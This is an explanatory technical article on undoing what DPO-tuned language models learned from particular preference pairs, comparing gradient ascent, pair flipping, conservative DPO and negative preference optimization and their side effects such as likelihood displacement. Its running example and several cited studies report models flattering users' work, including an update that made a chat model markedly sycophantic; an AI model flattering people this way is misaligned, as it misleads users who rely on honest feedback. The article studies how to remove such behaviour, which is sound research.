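# Reversing what a language model learned from specific preference pairs

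## What does it mean to reverse a learned preference?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and developers shape those probabilities in stages. They first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then tune it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better one. The better answer is called the chosen answer, and the worse one is called the rejected answer. The labels come from paid annotators, users or another model.

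Reversing a learned preference means updating a trained model to remove or invert the effect of particular preference pairs, without repeating the training. This is needed because some labels are mistakes and others go out of date when a company changes its policy, and deleting those pairs from the dataset doesn't undo the changes they made to the model's weights. The candidate methods are all small updates. Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the pair, pair flipping trains on the pair with its labels swapped, and negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the answer that the pair favoured. Most direct experiments use hundreds or thousands of pairs and models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Whether an update has worked depends on what the model was meant to become, which can be defined in more than one way.

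### Flattery about a poem

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks for comments. One answer is flattering and contains only warm praise for the imagery. The other is frank criticism that the second stanza repeats the first and the rhymes force the word order. Suppose also that annotators marked the flattering answer as chosen in several hundred pairs like this, and the model learned to flatter.

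The example is invented but realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants of that time to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions, then asked again about the same texts with a line such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem" in the prompt. The comments frequently became more positive. Newer models still have this problem. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers on moral reasoning and 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The Claude model's rate on chemistry questions was 0.3%. Most of the excessive praise was for what the user had produced, as in the poem case, and little was for the user as a person.

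### From pairs to a loss

A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, which is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. This log-probability is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

The older route from pairs to a tuned model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). RLHF maximises expected reward minus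 β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from just before preference tuning. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The best possible model π under that objective has a known form:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(reward/β) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can afford to compute it, since it runs over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives β log[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)] + β log Z, and because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. What remains is the margin:

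m = β [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ]

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), and training averages it over the dataset. Before the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a gradient proportional to σ(−m). This gradient is strong while m is negative and shrinks as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. With a single label per pair, the preference counts as certain, so the loss keeps falling as long as the margin rises. How far the poem pairs moved the model therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as well as on the labels.

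### A margin of zero is not indifference

Rearranging the definition of the margin shows what it leaves out:

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) + m/β

The left side is the tuned model's preference for one answer over the other, which is the reference model's preference plus whatever tuning added. If m is 0, the tuned model ranks the two answers exactly as the reference model does. The reference model may well favour flattery, because it learned from a great deal of polite text.

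This gap between margin and lean is large in practice. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, counted how often a model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Reference models often ranked pairs wrongly, and DPO rarely flipped the order. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two DPO-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, each ranked only 42% of the pairs in one common test set correctly. Longer answers get lower log-probabilities because of their length, and correcting for this raised the figures to 54% and 53%. Newer models may rank better, but for any model, a positive margin shows only that training pushed towards the chosen answer, not that the push was enough to make that answer the more probable one.

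Chen and colleagues also derive what perfect tuning would produce. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen answer, the ideal model's odds of giving that answer over the other are the reference model's odds times (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When raters are evenly split, this factor is 1, so the ideal model would return to the reference model's ranking, whether or not that ranking favors the flattering answer.

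### Three aims, three end states

People who want to undo the poem pairs may want different things. Removal means producing the model that developers would have gotten without the pairs. Neutralization means leaving the model with no preference between the flattering answer and the frank one. Inversion means making it prefer the frank answer. The table gives invented log-probabilities for two answers of equal length to a single poem, with β = 0.1.

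| Model | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Lean towards flattery | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −63 | +3 | 0 |
| After DPO on the poem pairs | −58 | −71 | +13 | 1.0 |
| Target for removal | −59 | −64 | +5 | 0.2 |
| Target for neutralization | −61 | −61 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Target for inversion | −66 | −60 | −6 | −0.9 |

A lean of 3 already makes the flattering answer about 20 times as likely as the frank one. The removal target keeps a lean of 5, because the reference model flattered to begin with and because other pairs in the dataset, about essays or business plans, pushed the same way. Someone who withdraws the poem pairs for legal reasons, say because an annotator revoked consent, has to accept that remaining lean. Neutralization needs a negative margin here, since the update must cancel the reference model's lean as well as the effect of training. An update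 that brings the margin from 1.0 down to 0 therefore overshoots the removal target and falls short of the neutralization target. Readers need to know which aim the update served to judge whether a margin of zero means the reversal worked.

Inverting a pair also assumes that the rejected answer is good. Annotators may have rejected a comment on the poem because it was cruel, and inverting that pair would teach the model to be cruel. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) call this the False Dichotomy Problem in *The Realignment Problem*. Their method, TRACE, checks both answers against the new policy. It inverts a pair only if the chosen answer breaks the policy and the rejected one complies, makes both answers less likely if both break it, and keeps the pair if the chosen answer is still acceptable. When both answers are bad, none of the three aims fits, because the pair does not contain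 an answer that anyone wants.

### Why retraining is the standard for removal

Removal has a definite right answer, at least in principle. It is the model produced by going back to the reference model, taking the poem pairs out of the dataset, and running DPO again with the same settings. Research on machine unlearning, the removal of training data's influence from a finished model, has long used this comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state it formally in *Position*. If D is the training data and F is the part to forget, unlearning is exact when the updated model has the same distribution as a model trained on D without F. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two retrainings give slightly different models. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other, in their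 weights or in their behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. On their usage, neutralization and inversion are changes of policy and need other standards of comparison. The natural standard for inversion is a model trained on corrected labels. In the conference version of *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) use such a model, tuned by DPO on fully re-annotated data, as the upper bound for their method.

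An update can also fail the retraining standard by changing the model too much. If the retrained model still gives rather rosy comments on poems, an updated model that gives harsh ones fails, even if it flatters far less than before.

When no retrained model is available, the reason is usually cost. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. This somewhat overstates the cost for preference pairs, because a developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the stages from the pairs onward. Those stages can still be long, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes re-running the full alignment pipeline as impractical when new failures call for targeted corrections. People outside the company may have a model's published weights but lack the earlier checkpoint, the dataset and the training settings.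 A developer who could retrain cheaply would also have little use for a reversal method. The retrained model is therefore mainly useful as a standard in experiments, where retraining is affordable because the model has 7 billion parameters and there are only a few thousand pairs.

Companies can quickly restore an earlier version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company first adjusted the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then rolled the whole model back within days. A rollback reliably removes the unwanted preference, but it also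 removes everything else the model learned from the update.

### One pair is not one preference

A preference such as "flatter poets" is a pattern across many prompts, and teaching one usually takes many pairs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment that used 1,000 pairs to teach two small models, of roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, a single preference, which was to disagree with a user who holds a wrong opinion. The control repeated the training on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels randomly shuffled, so the pairs no longer consistently favored disagreement.

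If a thousand pairs teach the same preference and one is removed, the model still learns it from the other 999. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* when they tried to measure how unlearning one example affects a Llama 2 model. The effect on the weights was "nearly negligible", so they compared groups of 32 examples instead. Their examples were single unwanted texts rather than pairs, so this doesn't prove the same is true of pairs, but there is little reason to expect one pair to have a larger effect.

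If a model retrained without the poem pair would behave just as before, then correctly removing that pair should also leave the model's behavior unchanged. An engineer can also push on that one pair until its margin turns negative, and get a model that gives frank feedback on that poem but still flatters every other poem. Finding which pairs taught the model the preference, and how much they duplicate one another, is a separate problem of tracing influence.

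Pairs that teach a model flattery may not look like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public sets of human comparisons for how strongly they validated the user. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' judgments from Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by ordinary users) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators sampled from five countries). Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, which weakens the claim that annotators reward flattery across the board. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that pairs rewarding deserved agreement may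 still teach a broader link between agreeing and being rewarded. If so, some of the model's flattery about bad poems came from pairs that rewarded honest praise of good ones, and a search for flattering pairs would not find them.

### Changing a ranking without erasing an answer

Many unlearning methods were developed to delete content, such as a private address or a passage from a copyrighted novel, and they succeed when the model can no longer produce it. Suppose instead that a preference pair contains an encouraging comment on a poem and a frank one. The model should still be able to write both, since a parent may want encouragement for a child's first verses and a poet about to submit to a magazine may want a frank assessment. A good reversal keeps both abilities and changes which comment the model tends to write when the user hasn't asked for either.

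Sen Sharma and colleagues make the same objection to standard unlearning methods, which they call "fact erasers". They argue that penalising answers that are merely out of favour risks damaging the model's general abilities. Yoon and colleagues point to a related flaw in how forgetting is scored. Many benchmarks treat failure to reproduce the reference answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses every question can score very well, just as a model that answered every poem with gibberish would have stopped flattering.

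The margin cannot rule this out, because it measures only a difference. Suppose an update lowers the log-probability of the flattering answer to −116 and that of the frank one to −110. The lean is −6 and the margin −0.9, the same as in the table's last row, but both answers are far less likely than before. The model now probably gives neither answer when it writes about poems. Judging an inversion therefore requires checking the two log-probabilities separately as well as the gap between them.

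### What a test has to measure

A test should first measure the log-probability of each answer in the target pairs, along with the lean and the margin, and compare them with the end state that the aim calls for. Scores on stored answers are not enough. Chen and colleagues found that a model's ranking of stored pairs and the quality of what it writes move together while the model stays close to its reference, but move in opposite directions once it has moved too far away. So the test should also have the model comment on new poems, and it can use Sharma and colleagues' existing comparison of prompts with and without "I wrote the poem".

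Related preferences need their own check, because an update meant to change feedback on poems may also alter feedback on essays or the model's general readiness to agree. Researchers call such untargeted changes spillover. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives a reason to worry about them. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts and other simple measures that made a single model less deferential to users also made it less willing to accept good information. A test that measured only flattery would miss that loss. Such gaps in testing can easily go unnoticed. In 2025, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o generally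 looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy.

General capability means how well the model does on tasks unrelated to the feedback, such as exam questions, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Developers often include a retain set in the update, made up of examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. Good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, so developers need separate benchmarks to check general capability.

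The last measurement is of the model's behaviour after further training. Developers keep tuning their models, and this may bring back a preference that had disappeared from the model's answers, which is called relearning. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little more fine-tuning restored information that a model had apparently lost. For the poem, one would train the model further on harmless data without poetry, then repeat the first measurement. If a retrained model exists, it should go through the same extra training, because it may also become more flattering, and only the difference between the two models would count against the reversal.

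## How do gradient ascent and pair flipping undo a preference pair?

Both updates use the DPO loss for the pair, −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Gradient ascent increases this loss, while pair flipping swaps the labels and then reduces the loss. "Chosen" and "rejected" always refer to the original labels, so the flattering comment on the poem is still the chosen answer after an engineer flips the pair.

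### Same direction, different force

Ordinary DPO raises the margin with weight σ(−m). Gradient ascent takes the same step backwards, so it lowers the margin with the same weight.

Swapping the labels turns m into −m and the loss into −log σ(−m), which rises with m at the rate σ(m). A downhill step on this loss therefore lowers the margin with weight σ(m). For a single pair, both updates change the model's parameters by

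change = −η · w · β [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here η is the learning rate, and each ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. The weight w is σ(−m) for ascent and σ(m) for flipping, and the two add up to 1. The rest of the formula is the same, so for a single pair and the same model parameters, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

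| Margin m | Weight in gradient ascent, σ(−m) | Weight in pair flipping, σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient ascent starts slowly on a pair the model has learned well, speeds up as the preference weakens, and is near full strength once the preference has reversed. Flipping the pair starts near full strength and weakens as the preference reverses.

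For a rough calculation, suppose that a step with weight 1 always lowers the margin by 0.01, although in a real model the amount varies as the parameters change. Ascent then needs about 2,200 steps to bring the margin from 3 to 0, but only 400 more to reach −3 and another 300 to reach −6. Flipping takes about 400 steps to go from 3 to 0, 2,200 more to reach −3, and another 39,000 to reach −6. Flipping never stops completely, but far below zero each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

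On this assumption, DPO would take 2,200 steps to raise the margin from 0 to 3, and ascent would take the same number to bring it back. Ascent is DPO run backwards, which is the usual argument for it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the intuition in unlearning research as an approximate "reverting" of gradient descent, although the ascent in that research mostly raises the loss of a single text and so pushes down one answer without raising another. For a pair, the intuition is exactly right only if DPO trained on that pair alone, in very small steps. Ascent and flipping would then both lead back along the same path and arrive at the original model when m reached 0. In practice, training mixes the pair with thousands of others that also move the parameters, takes larger steps, and uses an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next.

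Even in the artificial case, ascent needs a stopping rule, because the loss has no upper limit and ascent continues past the original model. Rafailov and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the danger. They tried a version of DPO without the factor σ(−m), so that the push did not weaken as the margin grew, and found that it could make the model degenerate. Their test concerned ordinary training, but ascent comes close to that unweighted push once the margin is well below zero.

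The two updates also weight pairs differently. Suppose an engineer is reversing two poem pairs, and one is still at a margin of 3 while the other has already reached −3. Ascent gives the pair that still needs reversing a weight of 0.05 and the finished one 0.95. Flipping swaps these weights. With several hundred pairs, the average margin can look good after ascent because a few pairs have become very negative, even though the most firmly learned ones have barely moved, so the engineer should look at the whole distribution of margins.

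The choice of optimiser changes the speeds but not this imbalance. Adam, which many developers use for fine-tuning, divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. If every pair in a batch has a weight of 0.05, Adam largely compensates for the small weight, so ascent takes far fewer steps to get started than the counts given above. But Adam can't rebalance two pairs within the same batch.

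### The reference model sets the end point

The reference model is frozen, so it does not affect the direction of the update. It does determine where the margin is zero, which affects the weight at every stage.

The obvious references for reversing a preference are the model from before preference tuning and the tuned model itself. An engineer who treats the reversal as a new round of DPO would naturally use the tuned model, because the reference in DPO is a copy of the starting model. An engineer who has the final parameters but no earlier checkpoint has to use it. The margin measured against the tuned model starts at 0 by definition. If the original training raised the margin against the earlier model to 3, the margin against the tuned model is −3 when the reversal has cancelled that increase.

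The table applies the earlier assumption of 0.01 per full-weight step to both choices.

| Update | Reference model | Weight at the start | Weight when the margin of 3 is cancelled | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair flipping | Before DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 400 |
| Pair flipping | Tuned model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| Gradient ascent | Before DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2,200 |
| Gradient ascent | Tuned model | 0.50 | 0.95 | 400 |

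When flipping uses the pre-DPO model as the reference, the update still has half its maximum weight when the margin returns to where training began, so it continues past that point and inverts what training added. When flipping uses the tuned model as the reference, the weight can be almost zero by then, but it fades regardless of how much there was to cancel, so the update doesn't reliably stop at cancellation. For a pair whose original margin was only 1, the weight at cancellation is still 0.27, and the update overshoots. For a pair with a margin of 10, the weight is almost zero long before the old preference is gone.

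A third option is to use no reference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a version of DPO like this among its training conditions, with the reference log-probabilities set to zero. The margin then equals β times the model's lean, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities. A margin of zero now means the model is indifferent between the answers. With flipping, the margin passes through zero at a weight of 0.5. The drawback is that no term in the loss involves the original model.

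None of these combinations settles at a useful margin on its own. In the poem example, pure flipping and pure ascent both move the margin past the targets for removal, neutralization and inversion. An engineer can measure the margin against the pre-DPO model and stop training at the right value, or use a loss that has its minimum there.

### Mixing original and flipped pairs

Such a loss needs no new mathematics. Suppose the training data contain the same prompt with the same two answers, A and B, many times over. A share p of the copies marks A as chosen, and the rest mark B. If m is the margin in favour of A, the average DPO loss is

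−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Its slope is σ(m) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = p, or equivalently where m = log[p/(1 − p)], a quantity called logit(p). Since the margin is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model, the best model satisfies

log-odds of A over B = log-odds in the reference model + logit(p)/β

Chen and colleagues derived this formula for raters who disagree; here, copies of a pair take the place of raters. Because logit(0.5) is 0, training on equal numbers of original and flipped copies changes nothing, however long it lasts, if the tuned model is the reference. If the pre-DPO model is the reference, training on the same data moves the tuned model back to where DPO began.

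Suppose, as in the poem example, that tuning has given the flattering answer an extra lead of 10 nats (units of natural log-probability), and that the tuned model is the reference. To cancel this extra lead at β = 0.1, the margin has to fall by 1, so flipped copies must make up σ(1), or about 73%, of the mix. The next table gives the mix for each aim in that example.

| Aim | Target lean towards flattery | Flipped share, tuned model as reference | Flipped share, pre-DPO model as reference |
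|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | +5 | 69% | 45% |
| Return to the pre-DPO ranking | +3 | 73% | 50% |
| Neutralization | 0 | 79% | 57% |
| Inversion | −6 | 87% | 71% |

The removal row is of little practical use because finding its target, +5, requires retraining. The neutralization row is more useful because an engineer can measure the model's current lean and calculate the mix from it.

Small errors in the mix of original and flipped pairs have large effects when β is small. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split shifts the log-odds by about 4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 58. Someone who adds "mostly flipped" data without calculating the share could easily end up many nats from the target.

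Supervised fine-tuning on the same mix raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how often it appears, so at the optimum A has probability p and B has 1 − p. The log-odds end at logit(p), wherever the model started. A balanced mix makes the two answers equally likely, and a mix with 73% frank comments makes the frank one 2.7 times as likely as the flattering one. This result is much less extreme than DPO's, and it doesn't depend on a reference model. But the same optimum leaves no probability for any other comment on the poem, which is bad if training gets anywhere near it.

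This idealized derivation assumes one prompt, the same two answers in both orders, a model that can set their probabilities freely, and training that runs to the end. Real datasets seldom contain a pair in both orders. In its "DPO shuffled" condition, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* swapped the preferred and rejected answers in each of 5,000 pairs with 50% probability, which removed the shared direction of preference from the data. Each pair still appeared in only one order, so a model could in principle learn 5,000 separate labels and end with large margins on all of them. The formula applies only to a preference that the pairs share, and only to the extent that the model learns that preference rather than each pair separately.

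Training also tends to stop before it reaches the theoretical optimum. Chen and colleagues found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was still far from it even after five epochs (passes over the data) of DPO. Pair flipping is DPO on swapped labels, so it probably also moves margins without changing many rankings. The margin may fall steadily during a reversal while the flattering comment remains more probable.

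### Losses for pairs with wrong labels

Researchers have used the same mix for years, under the name label smoothing, to protect training from annotators' mistakes. The DPO version is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives the loss for each pair as (1 − ε) times the ordinary DPO loss plus ε times the DPO loss with the answers swapped. With ε = 0.1, the margin settles at logit(0.9), about 2.2, instead of growing without limit. cDPO becomes a reversal method when ε is above 0.5, although it isn't intended as one. With ε = 0.73, a single copy of each poem pair gives the mix calculated above.

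cDPO treats every pair alike. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, it lost to plain DPO on six of seven benchmarks. Smoothing good labels has a cost, and the natural remedy is to estimate for each pair how likely its label is to be wrong.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this with a separate flip probability ε for every pair, which they estimate from the length of the answers, how predictable the model finds the text, and the margin. Their loss is

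−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

This loss equals the DPO loss at ε = 0 and the flipped loss at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5 the expression in brackets is always one half, so the pair has no effect on the model. cDPO averages two losses, whereas this loss averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm. As a result, its push against a wrong label is weaker when the model has learned that label thoroughly, which is the case reversal is meant to fix. With ε = 0.8, the push has a weight of 0.30 at m = 0 but only 0.12 at m = 3, compared with 0.50 and 0.95 under pure flipping.

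In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) set the flip probability without a regression. They start from a DPO-tuned model, keep full weight on pairs whose margin agrees with the label, and lower the weight of pairs whose margin contradicts it, reversing a pair if the contradiction is strong enough. When they fine-tuned a language model on data with 10 to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the share of flips rose. It even beat DPO trained on clean labels, which suggests either that the "clean" labels contained errors or that the method helps for some unrelated reason.

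Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurately any such method can detect flipped labels. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, judging from one annotation whether its label was flipped has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the pair's true margin d is known. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Because people disagree about close pairs even when no labels are flipped, a single surprising label on such a pair is weak evidence of flipping.

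Cho and colleagues also sort pairs into three states by margin. "Clean" pairs get the DPO loss, "flip" pairs get the flipped loss, and "tie" pairs get log(1 + e^|m|), which equals the flipped loss when the margin is above zero and the DPO loss when it is below. The tie loss therefore pushes the margin towards 0 from either side. With the pre-DPO model as reference, it would act as pair flipping that stops at the original ranking. Cho and colleagues use it for ambiguous pairs during training, not to reverse anything, so this application is untested. Their full method had a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next best method, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

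These results show that flipped losses can work on selected pairs without ruining a model of this size. They do not solve the problem of the poem pairs, because all three methods rely partly or entirely on the model's own margins. Training on several hundred pairs that agree with one another produces a model whose margins agree with all of them, so Luo and colleagues' method would leave those pairs at full weight. It can catch an isolated mistake that the rest of the data contradicts, but it can't tell a consistent pattern of flattery from a real preference. To reverse that pattern, someone has to use evidence from outside the model to decide which labels were wrong.

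### A restored margin with both answers lost

A reversal can also restore the margin while making both answers much less likely. For example, two answers might each start with a log-probability of −50, again with β = 0.1.

| Stage | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| After DPO | −55 | −80 | 2.5 |
| Reversal that lowers the chosen answer | −80 | −80 | 0 |
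| Reversal that raises the rejected answer | −55 | −55 | 0 |

Both reversals return the margin to zero, so the DPO loss on the pair is log 2, as it was before training. But in the third row, the log-probabilities of both answers are 30 nats below their starting values, which makes each answer about ten trillion times less likely than before. That probability has moved to other text, and the loss doesn't show which text.

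As in the second row, DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer, just more slowly than that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers over training, even though the loss has fallen. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

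They found the catastrophic kind even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They fine-tuned models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters on the chosen answers, then ran DPO on a prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The probability of the chosen token dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in every setting they report. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The tokens that gained probability there were mostly harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The outcome was worse when the two answers had similar meanings. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

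A model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's internal state at that point in the text. DPO on a one-token pair moves the state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. "No" and "Never" share most of their negative meaning, so the difference may contain very little of it and may even point towards "Yes".

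Longer answers behave in a similar way. Razin and colleagues add up the internal states that the model produces along each answer, giving a total H₊ for the chosen one and H₋ for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from set to set. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

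The score is not symmetric, so flipping a pair can change it. After the swap, the second term becomes H₋ · H₋. The states of current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions, so a longer answer usually has a larger total. If the chosen answer was the longer one, the original pair has a low score and is fairly safe to train on, but the flipped pair favours the shorter answer and has a high score. If the flattering comment on the poem runs to three paragraphs and the frank one to two sentences, for example, training on the pair may have caused little displacement, while reversing it could cause a lot. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but checking the scores of flipped pairs before using them takes only one pass over the data.

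In a larger experiment in the same paper, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests by training them on pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Where only one answer was a refusal, the label always favoured it. But the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. A reversal that trains a model to prefer one mild version of a comment over another could similarly move the model towards something that appears in neither version.

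### Why pushing down an unlikely answer hurts the others

Similar answers are one cause of displacement. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe another, the squeezing effect, which can occur even when the answers are not similar. A model with four possible tokens is enough to show it.

A gradient step that lowers a token's probability reduces that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gets nearly all of the increase. After the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, tokens whose scores rose by less than the average lose probability. The table shows one large step against the least likely token and, for comparison, one against the most likely token.

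| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| B | 5% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| C | 4% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D more than halves the probabilities of B and C, although the update didn't target them. If B is the first word of the frank comment, the model becomes less likely to start that comment. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of all the others.

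Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO on answers the models had not written, the log-probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all fell. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the most likely next token at each position along the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The probability had moved to whatever the model already favoured, which may be poor text, such as repeated phrases.

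After DPO, the chosen answer is usually the likelier of the two, and pushing down a likely answer does little collateral damage. The risk grows as the reversal makes that answer rarer. By then, pair flipping's updates are getting weaker while gradient ascent's are getting stronger, so ascent pushes hardest where the squeezing is worst. I therefore expect ascent to do more harm, though neither experiment compares the two as reversals. Old human-written pairs are a worse case for both methods, because the model may never have been likely to produce either answer word for word.

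The damage can also be very uneven within an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. If an answer's log-probability falls by 30 nats, three tokens may have lost 10 each while the rest barely changed. Per-token log-probabilities distinguish this from a general decline, and checking them requires no extra model computation because they are already computed to score the whole answer.

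### Keeping the answers available

Developers have two main defences against displacement in ordinary training, but only one is easy to apply when reversing a pair. Razin and colleagues got their best refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores. Someone who has to reverse a particular pair cannot discard it, but a substitute pair with a less similar alternative response may teach the model the same thing.

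The other defence is to add a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the answer that the update should favour. In the refusal experiment this also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. In a reversal of the poem pair, the term would raise the probability of the frank comment. This makes the fourth row of the earlier table more likely than the third, because making the flattering comment rare is no longer enough to meet the update's target. The term is useful only if the frank comment is worth making more likely. If both answers are unwanted, the pair contains no suitable answer for the term.

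Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to fine-tune the model on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected one was no longer improbable when DPO began lowering its probability. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. The equivalent before a reversal would be a short round of supervised training on both the flattering and the frank comment. This would briefly strengthen the flattery that the engineer wants to remove, leaving the flipped pairs more to undo.

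## What does negative preference optimization do to a pair?

Flipping a pair helps only if the rejected answer is worth making more likely. If it isn't, an engineer can still lower the probability of the preferred answer, which is the flattering comment in the poem example. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this with updates that shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Researchers developed it to replace gradient ascent on single texts, which can quickly wreck a model.

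### Gradient ascent on one answer

Ordinary training on a text reduces the loss −log π(text). Gradient ascent increases this loss, so it lowers log π(text) without limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Ascent on a pair also pushes the other answer up, but ascent on a single answer doesn't train the model toward any particular alternative.

Gradient ascent keeps lowering a token's score at full strength even after the model has stopped producing that token. If p is the token's probability, the gradient of log p with respect to its score is 1 − p. Ordinary training raises p, so this factor shrinks towards zero, whereas ascent lowers p, so the factor grows towards 1 and stays there.

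The damage spreads because most words in any answer are ordinary ones. Lowering the probability of "Your poem is full of striking images" also lowers the probability of "is" and "of", through parameters that the model uses for all its English.

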